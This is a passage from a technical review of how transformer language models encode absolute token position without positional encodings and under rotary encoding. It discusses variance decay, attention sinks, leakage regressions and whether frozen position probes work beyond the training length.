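At t = 500, an error of 0.0001 in 1/t shifts the estimated position by about 25 tokens. That is a 5% error, and the head would make it if the start token's score were just 0.05 higher than the others. Rounding can also shift the estimate by about two tokens, because bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, can be off by up to 0.0000076 when it stores a number near 1/500.

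The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Kazemnejad and colleagues also prove that later layers could use the count to compute distances. If the query at position t contains the pair (1, −t) and the key at position i contains (i, 1), their dot product is i − t. To see what training produces, they compared the attention patterns of small NoPE models with those of models that use other encodings. The NoPE patterns were most similar to those of T5's distance bias and least similar to those of sinusoidal vectors and RoPE. This suggests that trained NoPE models attend partly by distance, but the comparison doesn't show whether they compute distances from an explicit count.

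Attention patterns give some support to the idea that a model averages evenly over its context. According to Irie, the first layer of the 2019 models attended mainly to the current token, while the second attended evenly to the whole context. A layer that attends evenly could produce 1/t if the first token were recognizable. Even attention in the second layer would also fit Haviv and colleagues' finding that position becomes decodable only after the first layer.

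### Variance that shrinks with position

Chi and colleagues found a position signal that needs neither a marked token nor any training. They analysed a NoPE transformer whose weights are all independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The inputs are also random vectors, so they carry no information about position. Each token averages over one more vector than the token before it, and averaging more random vectors gives a shorter result, so later tokens have shorter averages.

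To calculate how much shorter, let d be the length of a hidden state and m the number of tokens available to the current one:

1. Layer normalization, a step that rescales each vector before attention, gives its coordinates a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Each coordinate of a value vector is a sum of d products of a weight and an input coordinate. Each product has variance σ², so the sum has variance dσ².
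3. The attention scores are all close to zero, so the softmax spreads the weights almost evenly, with about 1/m for each token.
4. The values of different tokens are uncorrelated. Averaging m of them divides the variance by m, which leaves dσ²/m.
5. The output matrix again sums d products, which multiplies the variance by dσ².

The variance of the attention output is therefore

$$
\mathrm{Var}(o_m) = \frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}.
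$$

Step 3 is the only approximation that depends on the settings. Chi and colleagues used GPT-like values, with d = 768, σ = 0.02 and 12 heads. The scores then have a variance of d²σ⁴/12, or 0.0079, so most weights are within about 10% of 1/m. With the same settings, the formula gives the following values:

| Token m | Variance of the attention output | Drop from this token to the next |
| --- | --- | --- |
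| 1 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.0094 | 0.00086 |
| 100 | 0.00094 | 0.0000093 |
| 500 | 0.00019 | 0.0000004 |

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) derives the same law and tests it by passing 32 random vectors through an untrained attention layer. The measured standard deviations matched the predicted curve almost perfectly.

Without the causal mask, every token would average over all L tokens in the sequence, so the variance would be d²σ⁴/L at every position. Chi and colleagues give this as the reason masked language models such as BERT fail to train without a positional encoding.

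### Why later positions are harder to decode

Haviv and colleagues observed a loss of precision later in the sequence. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the flattening of the variance curve, which they say makes the numerical optimization harder.

A probe's accuracy also has a statistical limit that better optimization could not remove, because the probe has to estimate the variance from the coordinates of one vector, as in the earlier squared-length example. With 768 coordinates, the error in m is at least 5%, or 25 tokens at the 500th token. This error grows in proportion to the position, whereas a fixed error in 1/t causes a position error that grows with the square of the position.

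Position is harder to estimate from the hidden state than from the attention output alone, because the model adds that output to the token's original vector, whose variance is σ², or 0.0004, at every position. From the 236th token onwards, the original vector contributes more to the total variance than the attention output does. At the 500th token, only about a third of the variance depends on position, and an estimate based on the total would typically be off by roughly 80 tokens. A probe could do better by giving more weight to the directions in which the attention output is strongest, but it would still become less accurate at later positions.

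### Whether normalization removes the signal

Layer normalization seems to be a problem for this account because it rescales each vector to a variance of 1, which erases any difference in overall length. The next layer, and in this case the probe too, receives the rescaled vector.

Chi and colleagues reply that the rescaling fixes only the average over all coordinates. Once a network has its random weights, those weights pass more of the attention output to some coordinates than to others. For coordinate j of the normalized vector, they find a variance of

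$$
\frac{m\sigma^2 + s_j}{m\sigma^2 + d^2\sigma^4},
$$

where $s_j$ depends on the fixed weights and averages about d²σ⁴. If $s_j$ is exactly average, the fraction is 1 at every position. If it is 10% above average, the variance is 1.10 at the first token and 1.03 at the 500th. So some position information does survive, but the formula doesn't show that it is easy to read. A single coordinate changes very little, and the probe has to combine hundreds of them.

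Their derivation leaves out the feed-forward network, which can add a different kind of signal. Li, Tong and colleagues found that untrained feed-forward layers push the vectors of unrelated random inputs towards a common direction, which depends only on the network's initial weights. This happens because ReLU and similar functions treat positive and negative inputs differently. When attention averages many of these vectors, their individual differences shrink but the common part does not.

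Li, Tong and colleagues prove that in a simplified model, with one feed-forward layer followed by even averaging over T tokens, the expected cosine similarity between the results for two unrelated sequences is T/(T + π − 1). Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The formula gives 0.32 for one token, 0.82 for ten and 0.98 for 128. Since the t-th token in a causal model averages over t tokens, later hidden states should point more closely in the common direction. Normalization does not remove this difference in direction, and the common direction is the same for every text. The result therefore implies that a position probe could use this signal, although the paper did not study such probes. The signal levels off as t grows, so it would help mainly with early positions.

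### From random networks to trained ones

Chi and colleagues trained a probe on their untrained network and confirmed that position is decodable. The probe's mean absolute error was lower than the constant predictor's and fell as the number of layers increased.

They then trained a 162-million-parameter NoPE model on web text and measured its attention weights and variances. In the lowest layer, attention was still close to even and the variance fell with position much as the formula predicts. Higher layers departed from both patterns, so the variance account describes them poorly.

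*On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) proves that even with trained attention weights, the variance of the output across random sequences tends to zero as the sequences get longer. The proof assumes that tokens are independent and that their values average to zero, but neither assumption holds exactly for language.

Repeated words also weaken the signal. Suppose that text used only K different tokens, all equally common, with unrelated value vectors of the same length. The squared length of an even average over m tokens, relative to that of a single token, would then be

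$$
\frac{1}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{1}{m}.
$$

The squared length is 1/m when K is unlimited, as in the analysis of Chi and colleagues, and always 1 when K = 1, because the same token repeats. With five different tokens, it never falls below 0.2, and it drops by only a tenth between the 16th and 32nd tokens, whereas with unlimited K it would halve. Chi and colleagues list the assumption that all tokens differ as a limitation and suggest using word frequencies to make the estimate more realistic.

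### Neighbours that resemble each other

Zuo and colleagues propose that position is encoded in the relations between hidden states. Under a causal mask, attention at the 10th token averages ten vectors, nine of which are also in the 9th token's average. If the vectors are orthogonal, equal in length and weighted equally, the cosine similarity between the j-th and i-th averages is $\sqrt{j/i}$ for $j < i$. The 10th average therefore has a similarity of 0.95 to the 9th, 0.71 to the 5th and 0.32 to the 1st.

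Their measure of this pattern, which the previous section described informally, is the adjacency score. Let $C_{ki}$ be the cosine similarity between the hidden states at positions k and i. The score for token k is the share of pairs among the first k tokens in which the nearer one is more similar to it:

$$
P_k = \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}} \sum_{i<j\le k} \mathbf{1}[C_{ki} < C_{kj}] .
$$

If the fourth token has similarities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 to the first three tokens and 1 to itself, five of the six pairs of similarities are in the right order and the score is 0.83. The score for a sequence is the average over its tokens. Random similarities give about 0.5.

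They trained their six-layer models on four tasks that use short strings of digits: adding numbers, reversing a string, finding where a digit first occurs (indexing), and working out how a string has been reordered (ordering). Each cell of the table gives the score before training, then the score after.

| Hidden states from | Addition | Reversal | Indexing | Ordering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
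| Embeddings | 0.47 → 0.48 | 0.49 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.55 | 0.49 → 0.56 |
| Layer 1 | 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.97 → 0.91 | 0.98 → 0.80 | 0.98 → 0.89 |
| Layer 2 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.98 |
| Layer 3 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.96 |
| Layer 4 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.88 | 1.00 → 0.77 |
| Layer 5 | 1.00 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.82 | 0.99 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 0.80 |
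| Layer 6 | 1.00 → 0.85 | 0.99 → 0.83 | 0.99 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.76 |

One layer of causal attention is enough to produce the pattern if attention is fairly even. When Zuo and colleagues made the initial weights ten times larger (σ = 0.2), the first-layer score for reversal fell from 0.97 to 0.55. The variance of the attention scores is proportional to σ⁴, so it increased 10,000-fold, and each token then attended mainly to a few others.

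They also scored how well the variance of the hidden states orders the tokens. In the first layer of the trained models, variance did slightly better than similarity, averaging 0.95 against 0.89 over the four tasks. By the sixth layer, its score had fallen to 0.61, against 0.82 for similarity. This agrees with Chi and colleagues' finding that the variance pattern held only in the lowest layer of their own trained model.

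Similarity between hidden states also better explains how a model could use position, because attention compares queries with keys by a dot product and so can respond to similarity directly. In *Behind RoPE*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that Chi and colleagues do not explain how a transformer would use the variance of a single hidden state. Kim, Liu and colleagues also prove that in a simplified transformer with no learned weights, second-layer attention scores rise steadily towards the nearest tokens. Applying the causal mask to unrelated inputs is enough to produce this pattern.

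A 1.5-billion-parameter NoPE model trained on web text showed the same pattern when tested on the first 50 tokens of 1,000 documents. Its second layer gave higher scores to later keys, as predicted, but the effect was much stronger than in the stripped-down version, so the learned weights evidently amplify it. The first feed-forward network reversed the pattern and the next normalization restored it, which is still unexplained.

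This signal depends on absolute position as well as the distance between tokens. By the $\sqrt{j/i}$ rule, adjacent tokens have a similarity of 0.71 at the start of the text and 0.999 around the 500th token.

### Two probes that disagree about untrained networks

Zuo and colleagues trained probes to predict position from three inputs: the raw attention output vector, the variance of that vector, and its cosine similarity to the vector at the last position. In trained models, similarity gave the best predictions at almost every layer, and raw vectors beat variance from layer 2 to layer 6. In untrained models, raw vectors were the worst input. Zuo and colleagues conclude that untrained networks contain no fixed or absolute position information, only relative information.

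This seems to contradict Chi and colleagues, whose probe decoded position from the raw vectors of an untrained network. But the two studies used different probes, inputs and sequence lengths (see the earlier table of settings). Chi and colleagues also used a 12-layer network rather than a six-layer one, and they trained and tested their probe on the same kind of random vectors, while Zuo and colleagues tested theirs on unseen digits.

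Zuo and colleagues conclude more than their results support. The variance is computed from the raw vector, so any position information in the variance is also in the vector. If a probe does better with the variance than with the whole vector, it has failed to learn to compute the variance. The similarity probe isn't directly comparable with the other two because it gets information from a second hidden state whose position is known. Under the $\sqrt{j/i}$ rule, a token's similarity to the 32nd token is enough to determine its position.

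The raw-vector probe probably failed mainly because the digits changed between training and testing. With only five digits in the training data, an average over more and more tokens approaches the average of those five digits' vectors. If the vectors are unrelated, the share of the running average's squared length that lies in the direction of the five-digit average rises from 20% at the first token to 89% at the 32nd. A probe trained on the digits 5 to 9 can use this much more easily than the variance to predict position. On the digits 0 to 4, however, the hidden states approach a different average, roughly at right angles to the first, and the clue disappears. Random vectors contain no such clue if the researchers draw new ones for every batch, so the probe of Chi and colleagues had to rely on something that does not depend on the content.

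The amount of data may have contributed. Chi and colleagues trained on 160,000 sequences, counting any repeats, and Zuo and colleagues on 1,600 samples. More data makes it easier for a probe to learn a function as difficult as the variance of hundreds of coordinates. But a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because probes did better on raw vectors from trained models with the same 1,600 samples.

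The probe's failure on the new digits doesn't fit with the common direction that Li, Tong and colleagues found, which doesn't depend on the input and so should have helped the probe there too. That direction grows stronger with depth, so it may have been too weak in a six-layer network. Repeating the experiment of Zuo and colleagues with all ten digits in both the training and test data would show how much of the failure came from the change of digits.

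The experiments therefore test different things. Chi and colleagues show that an untrained network's hidden states contain some information about absolute position, while Zuo and colleagues show that a probe trained on some content may be unable to read position from other content. The second finding matters more for how a model itself uses position, since later layers would have to read position whatever the words are.

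### What untrained networks imply about learning

The title of Haviv and colleagues' paper says that language models without positional encodings "still learn positional information". A probe's success on a trained model does not by itself show that the model learned this information, because a probe can also recover position from an untrained network.

To attribute a signal to training, researchers must compare the trained model with an untrained copy of the same architecture, using the same texts and the same kind of probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes such comparisons for properties other than position. In one test, a linear probe predicted the geographical location of places from the last layer of a small language model with an $R^2$ of about 0.38, even though every transformer layer had random weights and only the embeddings were trained. The same score from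 the fully trained model would not have been evidence that its layers had learned geography. In a NoPE model, the embeddings contain no position information, so the appropriate baseline is a fully randomized network, and a constant predictor alone is too lenient.

The evidence so far suggests that training changes the form of the position signal more than it creates one. The clearest evidence is that Zuo and colleagues' probes could decode position from the raw vectors of trained models even for digits absent from the probes' training data, which suggests that training builds a position code less tied to content. Training also seems to remove position information from the upper layers, since decoding improves with depth in untrained networks but worsens in the final layers of trained ones. However, Chi and colleagues did not run their probe on their trained model, so this comparison combines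 studies with different inputs.

Training also has to make attention respond to position. Gelberg and colleagues prove that at the start of training, when token embeddings are all close to one another, a NoPE model's attention is spread almost evenly across positions, and the gradients that could make it uneven are small. In their measurements, the gradients pushing attention towards the current or previous token were consistently larger with RoPE, and the RoPE model had a lower loss throughout training. Near-even attention makes position decodable in an untrained NoPE network, but it also indicates that the network is not yet using position to direct attention.

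## Absolute position in models with rotary encoding

With RoPE, a head's score for two tokens depends on position only through the distance between them, provided that the unrotated query and key contain no positional information. Numbering the tokens of a text from 1,000 instead of 0 leaves every hidden state unchanged in exact arithmetic. Putting 1,000 extra tokens in front of the text can change the hidden states, because the causal mask lets the original tokens attend to the new ones. Apart from rounding errors, information about a token's absolute position in a RoPE model must therefore come from what precedes the token rather than from its number.

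### How the softmax depends on position

Even if every score depends on distance alone, the attention weights do not. Let $f(d)$ be the score at distance $d$, and count tokens from 0. Ruscio and colleagues write the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ as

$$
a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(f(i-j))}{\sum_{d=0}^{i}\exp(f(d))} .
$$

The denominator has $i+1$ terms, so it grows along the text. Suppose the exponentiated score is 1 for the token itself and halves with each step back. The denominator is then 1 for the first token, 1.5 for the second, 1.75 for the third and almost exactly 2 from the tenth onwards. The weight a token gives itself falls from 100% to 67%, then 57%, and soon settles at 50%. If a head instead scores all distances equally, its weights keep shrinking as $1/(i+1)$. Heads that attend mostly to nearby tokens can therefore signal position only near the start of a text, while heads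 that also attend to distant tokens can do so further along.

### The first token as a reference point

A change in a head's attention weights alters its output only if the value vectors differ, and the first token's value vector is often very distinctive. Ruscio and colleagues examined Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, where every text begins with the start token. They found that the start token's hidden state did not vary across eight prompts and that, in the middle layers, it was about 14 times as long as a typical vector.

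Many heads give the first token a large share of their attention, making it an "attention sink". Suppose its exponentiated score is 100 times that of any other token. It then receives 92% of the tenth token's attention, 50% of the hundredth's and 9% of the thousandth's. As position increases, the head's output moves steadily away from the first token's value, which gives later layers a position code much like the counting construction for NoPE.

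The attention sink follows the start token rather than staying at a fixed position. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token to position 8, the strongest sink head in each of Llama and Mistral gave it over 90% of its attention. Qwen-2.5-3B has no start token, so the first word becomes the sink, whatever it is. In two heads of its sixth layer, the identity of that word explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the main direction of each head's output.

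*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that under a causal mask the first token's influence grows with depth, since later tokens also receive it indirectly through the tokens in between. With even attention, for example, the third token gets 33% of its content from the first token after one layer and 61% after two. The second token gets 50% and then 75%, so the share still depends on position. The proof leaves out the step in which each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so the first token's influence should grow much more slowly in real models.

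Even without a causal mask, a model can recover absolute position from distances if it has a reference point. *Rotary Masked Autoencoders are Versatile Learners* (2025) gave a RoPE model ten identical values at random positions between 0 and 50 and trained it to predict those positions. With an extra learned token in the input as a reference point, the mean squared error was 0.0031. Without the token, it was 200.33, hardly better than the 208 from always answering 25. These results show what a model with rotary encoding can learn when its training task requires absolute position, but language modelling may not require it.

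### Measuring leakage in attention

Ruscio and colleagues set out to measure how much absolute position reaches the attention of causal RoPE models. For each head, they sampled 4,000 query-key pairs from 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. They first fitted a regression with one free parameter for every distance, so that any pattern based on distance alone, however irregular, would count as relative position. Then they added the absolute positions $i$ and $j$ as predictors. Their measure of leakage is the gain in explained variance,

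$$
\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{distance and position}} - R^2_{\text{distance only}} .
$$

Once the distance is known, $i$ determines $j$, so the second regression gains only one linear term. The value may therefore be too low for a head whose scores vary nonlinearly with position.

The highest value for a single head was 0.049 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.108 in Qwen and 0.241 in Mistral. In the Mistral head, absolute position accounts for 24% of the variance beyond what distance explains. Averages over all heads were much lower, between 0.012 and 0.018. Llama's average was about the same on random tokens as on real text, so the leakage does not depend on meaningful content.

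To separate the two sources, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from the trained models. Every query then attends to all 256 tokens, so the denominator always has the same number of terms. They attributed any leakage that remained to position-dependent hidden states, and the leakage that disappeared to the mask.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leakage in the first five positions, with mask | 0.296 | 0.254 | 0.313 |
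| The same, without mask | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.161 |
| Share attributed to the mask | 62% | 80% | 49% |
| Leakage without mask / with mask, whole model | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| The same ratio, range across layers | 0.50–0.70 | 0.15–0.30 | 0.5–0.9 |

They attribute the differences between models to Qwen's adjusted rotation frequencies and Mistral's sliding window, which limits attention to recent tokens. With only one model of each kind, the evidence for either explanation is weak. The window is especially unlikely to be the cause because it spans 4,096 tokens in the original Mistral, so it could not restrict attention within a 256-token passage.

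### Problems with the division into two sources

The first difficulty is that the regression, as defined, predicts scores before the softmax. The denominator is computed after them, so it can affect a layer's scores only through the hidden states that layer receives from earlier layers. The first layer's queries and keys come straight from the embeddings, so removing the mask cannot change their products. The ratio in the table's last row should therefore be exactly 1 in the first layer, but it is about 0.5 in Mistral's first layer and well below 1 in every layer of the other two models.

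Perhaps some of the regressions used attention weights instead. The softmax denominator would then matter directly, but the finding would be less surprising, because RoPE does not guarantee that weights depend only on distance.

The last two rows of the table also contradict each other. The whole-model ratio is a weighted average of the layer ratios, so it must lie within their range. It lies below the range for all three models, and far below it for Mistral.

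The assumption that the two sources are additive is also doubtful. If they were, removing the mask could only lower the leakage. But for queries at positions 5 to 11, the leakage rose from 0.080 to 0.090 in Llama and from 0.070 to 0.078 in Mistral, which would make the mask's share negative. Ruscio and colleagues say these differences are within statistical error. But the sources also interact, because the denominator determines how much of the first token's value each later token receives. Removing the mask from a model trained with one also changes its hidden states. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the sum as approximate.

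### Could the first token explain the pattern alone?

Leakage falls about fourfold after the first five positions and is small beyond the first 25 tokens. Ruscio and colleagues take this as support for the denominator account, because the denominator changes fastest at the start. A simpler explanation is also possible, since a head that gives the first token an unusual score and treats all other positions alike would produce nearly the same curve. The first token is the key in a third of the pairs when the query is one of the first five tokens, but in under 1% when the query is after position 100. The second column below gives the leakage that such a head would produce, assuming a separate regression for each range and evenly drawn pairs.

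| Query position | Unusual first token only | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–4 | 0.43 | 0.296 | 0.254 | 0.313 |
| 5–11 | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| 12–24 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| 25–49 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 50–99 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 100–199 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

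The match is close enough that the decline is little evidence about the denominator. The scores of such a head single out the first token but do not distinguish the 50th from the 100th. Its attention weights still change along the text because the softmax, which is applied after the scores are computed, gives the first token a shrinking share. The same explanation would fit Qwen's large drop when the mask is removed, because Qwen has no start token and only the mask sets its first token apart. But it can't account for the strongest heads, since over a whole passage it yields a leakage of only about 0.012, far below the peaks in Qwen and Mistral. Repeating the regression without the pairs that involve the first token would show how much graded position information the scores contain.

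Ruscio and colleagues tested the first token's role in Llama-3.2-3B. Replacing its embedding with that of a random vocabulary item cut the leakage in the first five positions from 0.115 to 0.068, a 40% reduction. However, they ran this test with the mask off, which lets the first token attend to the whole passage, so its hidden state is no longer fixed. The result shows that the first token's embedding matters in that altered network, but the reduction could be quite different with the mask on. Replacing the first token's hidden state at every layer with an average of mid-passage states raised the leakage to 0.147, but this may not have made the first token ordinary, because an average of many states is itself an unusual vector.

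### Evidence from scores and hidden states

Kim and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. They averaged the attention scores before the softmax over 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, then subtracted the mean score at each distance. If scores depended only on distance, nothing would remain. Almost nothing remained in the first layer, as expected, but the following layers showed a clear pattern in which the earliest keys stood out. The pattern's values were within about ±1, compared with about ±10 for the scores themselves. In a simulation without learned weights, the pattern appeared only with a causal mask. This is more direct evidence than the regression that the mask is a source of the pattern, acting through hidden states.

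The best evidence for graded position information further into a text comes from Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*. They averaged hidden states over 2,000 random strings of length 1,000, ignored the first 30 tokens, and searched for individual coordinates whose values rise or fall steadily with position. They found them in several RoPE models, including coordinate 213 of Mistral-7B.

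They then changed the mask and the numbering separately. Preventing tokens 400 to 600 from attending to the tokens before them strongly disturbed the coordinate. Subtracting 200 from the position numbers of the same tokens barely changed it. The signal therefore comes mainly from what a token can attend to, not from the rotation set by its position number. Averaging and smoothing remove most of the variation due to content, so the curves do not show how precisely position can be read from a single hidden state.

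It is less clear how much of this signal passes through the first few tokens. Dong and colleagues deleted the attention values of the first four tokens in their 1.1-billion-parameter models and compared the position averages of later tokens with those from the intact models. In the NoPE model, the cosine similarity was −0.16, so the averages had changed completely. In the RoPE model, it was 0.84, and perplexity rose only from 6.06 to 11.98. The RoPE model seems to depend less on these tokens, but the averages at all positions share a large common component, which can keep the similarity high even if the differences between positions disappear.

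### Rounding errors

In practice, rounding can give a RoPE model a little information about the position numbers themselves. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, found that adding a constant to all position numbers in Llama-2-7B changed the attention weights in bfloat16, mostly for the first token, but not in a 32-bit format. When they trained the model on packed documents with a mask between them, restarting the numbering in each document improved performance on long texts, although in exact arithmetic it should make no difference.

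Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026, *Short Data, Long Context*) repeated the same 2,048-token block 64 times in the input of Llama 4 Scout and compared the hidden states of corresponding tokens. The hidden states grew further apart with depth, which the researchers attribute to RoPE's rotations. Rotation alone cannot be the reason, because if each block attended only to itself, all 64 copies would have the same hidden states apart from rounding. Attention between blocks is the likelier cause. The model also has some layers without RoPE.

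### Direct probes of causal RoPE models

None of these measurements gives the error of a position probe. Leakage describes a head's attention, and a hidden state could contain precise position information that no head's scores reflect. Ruscio and colleagues came closest to a probe when they found the linear direction that best predicts position in one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, but they did not report its prediction error. Removing that direction lowered the average leakage by only 3%. Switching off 52 random heads, a tenth of the total, lowered leakage by 17%, while switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the sink lowered it by 8%.

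They conclude that the signal is spread over many directions. This is plausible, since a curved position code needs several dimensions. But they used random heads as the control for removing a single direction, and removing a random direction would have been fairer.

The closest direct result comes from *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, which reports a decodability of about 15% for its HoPE model. This corresponds to an average error of about 1,715 tokens, against 2,016 for the constant predictor. Decodability had risen by less than a percentage point since an earlier stage of training. The study also trained RoPE models but compared decodability only for NoPE, T5 biases and HoPE. *Shifting Mechanisms* probes causal RoPE models, but for an item's place in a list rather than its token index.

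Probes for absolute position might score higher on a standard causal RoPE model than on either the HoPE model or the RoPE encoder of Lequeu and colleagues, which has no causal mask. The steady coordinates that Yu and colleagues found suggest that a probe would recover some position information beyond the first few tokens. Training linear and MLP probes on such a model, leaving out the first token and plotting the error by position, would show how much.

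## Probing beyond the training length

Language models often receive inputs longer than any in their training data. A frozen-probe test checks whether a position signal learned within the training length can still be read beyond it. The researcher fits a probe on positions inside the training length, freezes its weights, and applies it to positions past that length.

The rest of the probe must also stay fixed, including the means and standard deviations used to standardise the hidden states. If the probe learned to output 1 for position 8,191, the right output for position 16,382 is 2, so the researcher should not cap the predictions at 1. With a causal model, the researcher can check the setup by comparing the probe's error on the first 8,192 tokens of a longer input with its error on ordinary test documents. The two should match because later tokens cannot affect earlier hidden states.

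### One attention design, several encodings

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* applies this test to language models with 345 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens (8K). The probed models share an attention design called HiLS and differ in their positional encoding.

*Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced HiLS to reduce the computation needed to process long inputs. The model divides the text into chunks and ends each with a landmark token, which it uses to compute a summary of the chunk. Each token scores the summaries of earlier chunks and attends only to the 32 highest-scoring chunks and a local window of about 512 tokens. With 63 text tokens per chunk, this comes to about 2,500 tokens, however long the text is. The chunk scores also determine how much each chunk contributes to the output, so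 ordinary language-model training improves the selection.

One of the models uses NoPE, another adds T5's distance biases to the same design, and a third uses HoPE, which Chen, Lv and colleagues (2024) derived from RoPE in *HoPE*. They found that the coordinate pairs that complete between half a turn and a full turn over the training length cause problems on longer inputs, because they reach angles the model has never seen. Slower pairs settled into nearly constant patterns and contributed little information about position. HoPE therefore rotates only the faster pairs, which go through every angle in training. The probed HoPE model rotates the 23 of 32 pairs in each head that complete a full turn within 4,096 tokens.

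### Position and retrieval pull apart

The study measured long-context ability with three tasks from *RULER* (2024), a benchmark that hides short facts, or "needles", in long distracting text. The model had to retrieve a single needle, pick the right ones from several, or follow a chain of variable assignments. An answer counted as correct only if the model predicted every token correctly. The table gives the average score over the three tasks, with 100 examples of each, and decodability averaged over the 16 layers.

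| Encoding | Decodability at 10,000 steps | Decodability at 30,000 steps | Retrieval at 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K | 512K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NoPE | 40.29% | 47.48% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 22.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| T5 biases | 33.42% | 36.72% | 92.0% | 87.7% | 82.0% | 65.3% | 63.0% |
| HoPE | 14.28% | 14.91% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 85.7% | 80.7% |
| RoPE | Not probed | Not probed | 72.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

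The three probed models retrieve about equally well at the training length. At 128K, their order is the reverse of their order on decodability.

Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, the NoPE model's decodability rose by about seven percentage points, and the probes' average error fell from roughly 1,200 to 1,060 tokens. The model's retrieval score at 8K, its training length, rose from 82.3% to 88.7% (the paper's text and its task scores differ by 0.3 points here). At 128K, 16 times the training length, the score fell from 42.0% to 1.0%.

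The frozen probes came from the final checkpoints. In the NoPE and T5 models, the error of probes on the intermediate layers stayed low up to about 16K, then grew towards 32K. The NoPE model's retrieval also worsened, from a fair score at 16K to a poor one at 32K. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* interprets these results as support for "positional overfitting", in which a model comes to depend on position patterns that hold only within the training length. It also cites Puvvada and colleagues (2025), whose probes on NoPE models likewise lost accuracy beyond the training length.

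This explanation is right only if the model's position signal breaks down on longer inputs and that breakdown causes the decline in retrieval. The frozen probes provide direct evidence only about whether the signal breaks down, and that evidence is ambiguous.

### A frozen probe can fail on a perfect signal

The probe here is a small neural network applied outside its training range. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of wide two-layer ReLU networks approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In their experiments, this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. Such a network can therefore fit a curve closely where it has data but miss the rest of it.

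The 1/m code from the toy examples shows what this could do to a position probe. Suppose the hidden state contains exactly 1/m at the m-th token, at every length, and a probe has learned to invert this perfectly up to 8,192. If the probe then continues in a straight line, its prediction for a later token is

$$
\hat{m} = 16{,}384 - \frac{8{,}192^2}{m}.
$$

The probe predicts 12,288 for token 16,384 and 14,336 for token 32,768, and it can never predict more than 16,384. Its error grows from 4,096 to 18,432 tokens even though the signal stays perfect. The real signal probably isn't a plain 1/m code, since the number of tokens a HiLS token attends to stops growing after about 2,500, but any code that changes less and less as position increases would cause the same problem.

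Using GELU rather than ReLU does not make the position probes reliable beyond their training range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units, the same width as the probes, to square numbers between −3 and 3. Given 200, it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. That network had one input, but a position probe has 1,024, and networks with many inputs can behave differently. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions on unfamiliar inputs often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess without any input. For these probes, that guess would be near position 4,160, the middle of their training range. A frozen probe's predictions could therefore continue in a straight line or return towards the middle, and in both cases the probe would fail even if the hidden states still identified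 every position.

Seen this way, the success up to 16K is more informative than the failure after it. A probe that never predicted a position above 8,191 would be off by 8,192 tokens by 16K. If the error is much lower than that, the position signal must stay regular well past the training length, which counts against the idea that it breaks down at that length. The size of the error is hard to judge because the study plots it as a fraction of 32,768 tokens. On that scale, even the HoPE probes' average error within the training length, about 1,715 tokens, is only 0.05.

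### The missing refitted probe

The next step is to fit new probes on positions between 8K and 32K and test them on other documents of the same lengths. A low error would mean that the hidden layers still contain the position information and the frozen probes failed to decode it, while a high error would suggest that much of it is gone.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows how much this comparison can matter. When a language model was trained further, frozen probes for properties of its text fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. A linear map with an offset, fitted between the old and new hidden states, restored their performance in all nine cases, so the information had only changed form. In a different experiment, the information had disappeared, and new probes lost accuracy too. The hidden states in this study changed because of further training rather than longer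 inputs, but in either setting, a frozen probe's accuracy alone is not enough to determine whether information has disappeared or only changed form.

Refitted position probes would need their own baseline, because the constant predictor's error is 6,144 tokens for positions from 8,192 to 32,767, not 2,016. Some loss of precision is also expected, since a signal that flattens with position makes later tokens harder to tell apart even when nothing has gone wrong.

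As a simpler control, researchers could fit a probe on the first 4,096 positions and apply it unchanged to the next 4,096. The language model has seen all these positions in training, so a sharp rise in error on the second set would show that probes of this kind extrapolate poorly, regardless of how the model handles longer inputs.

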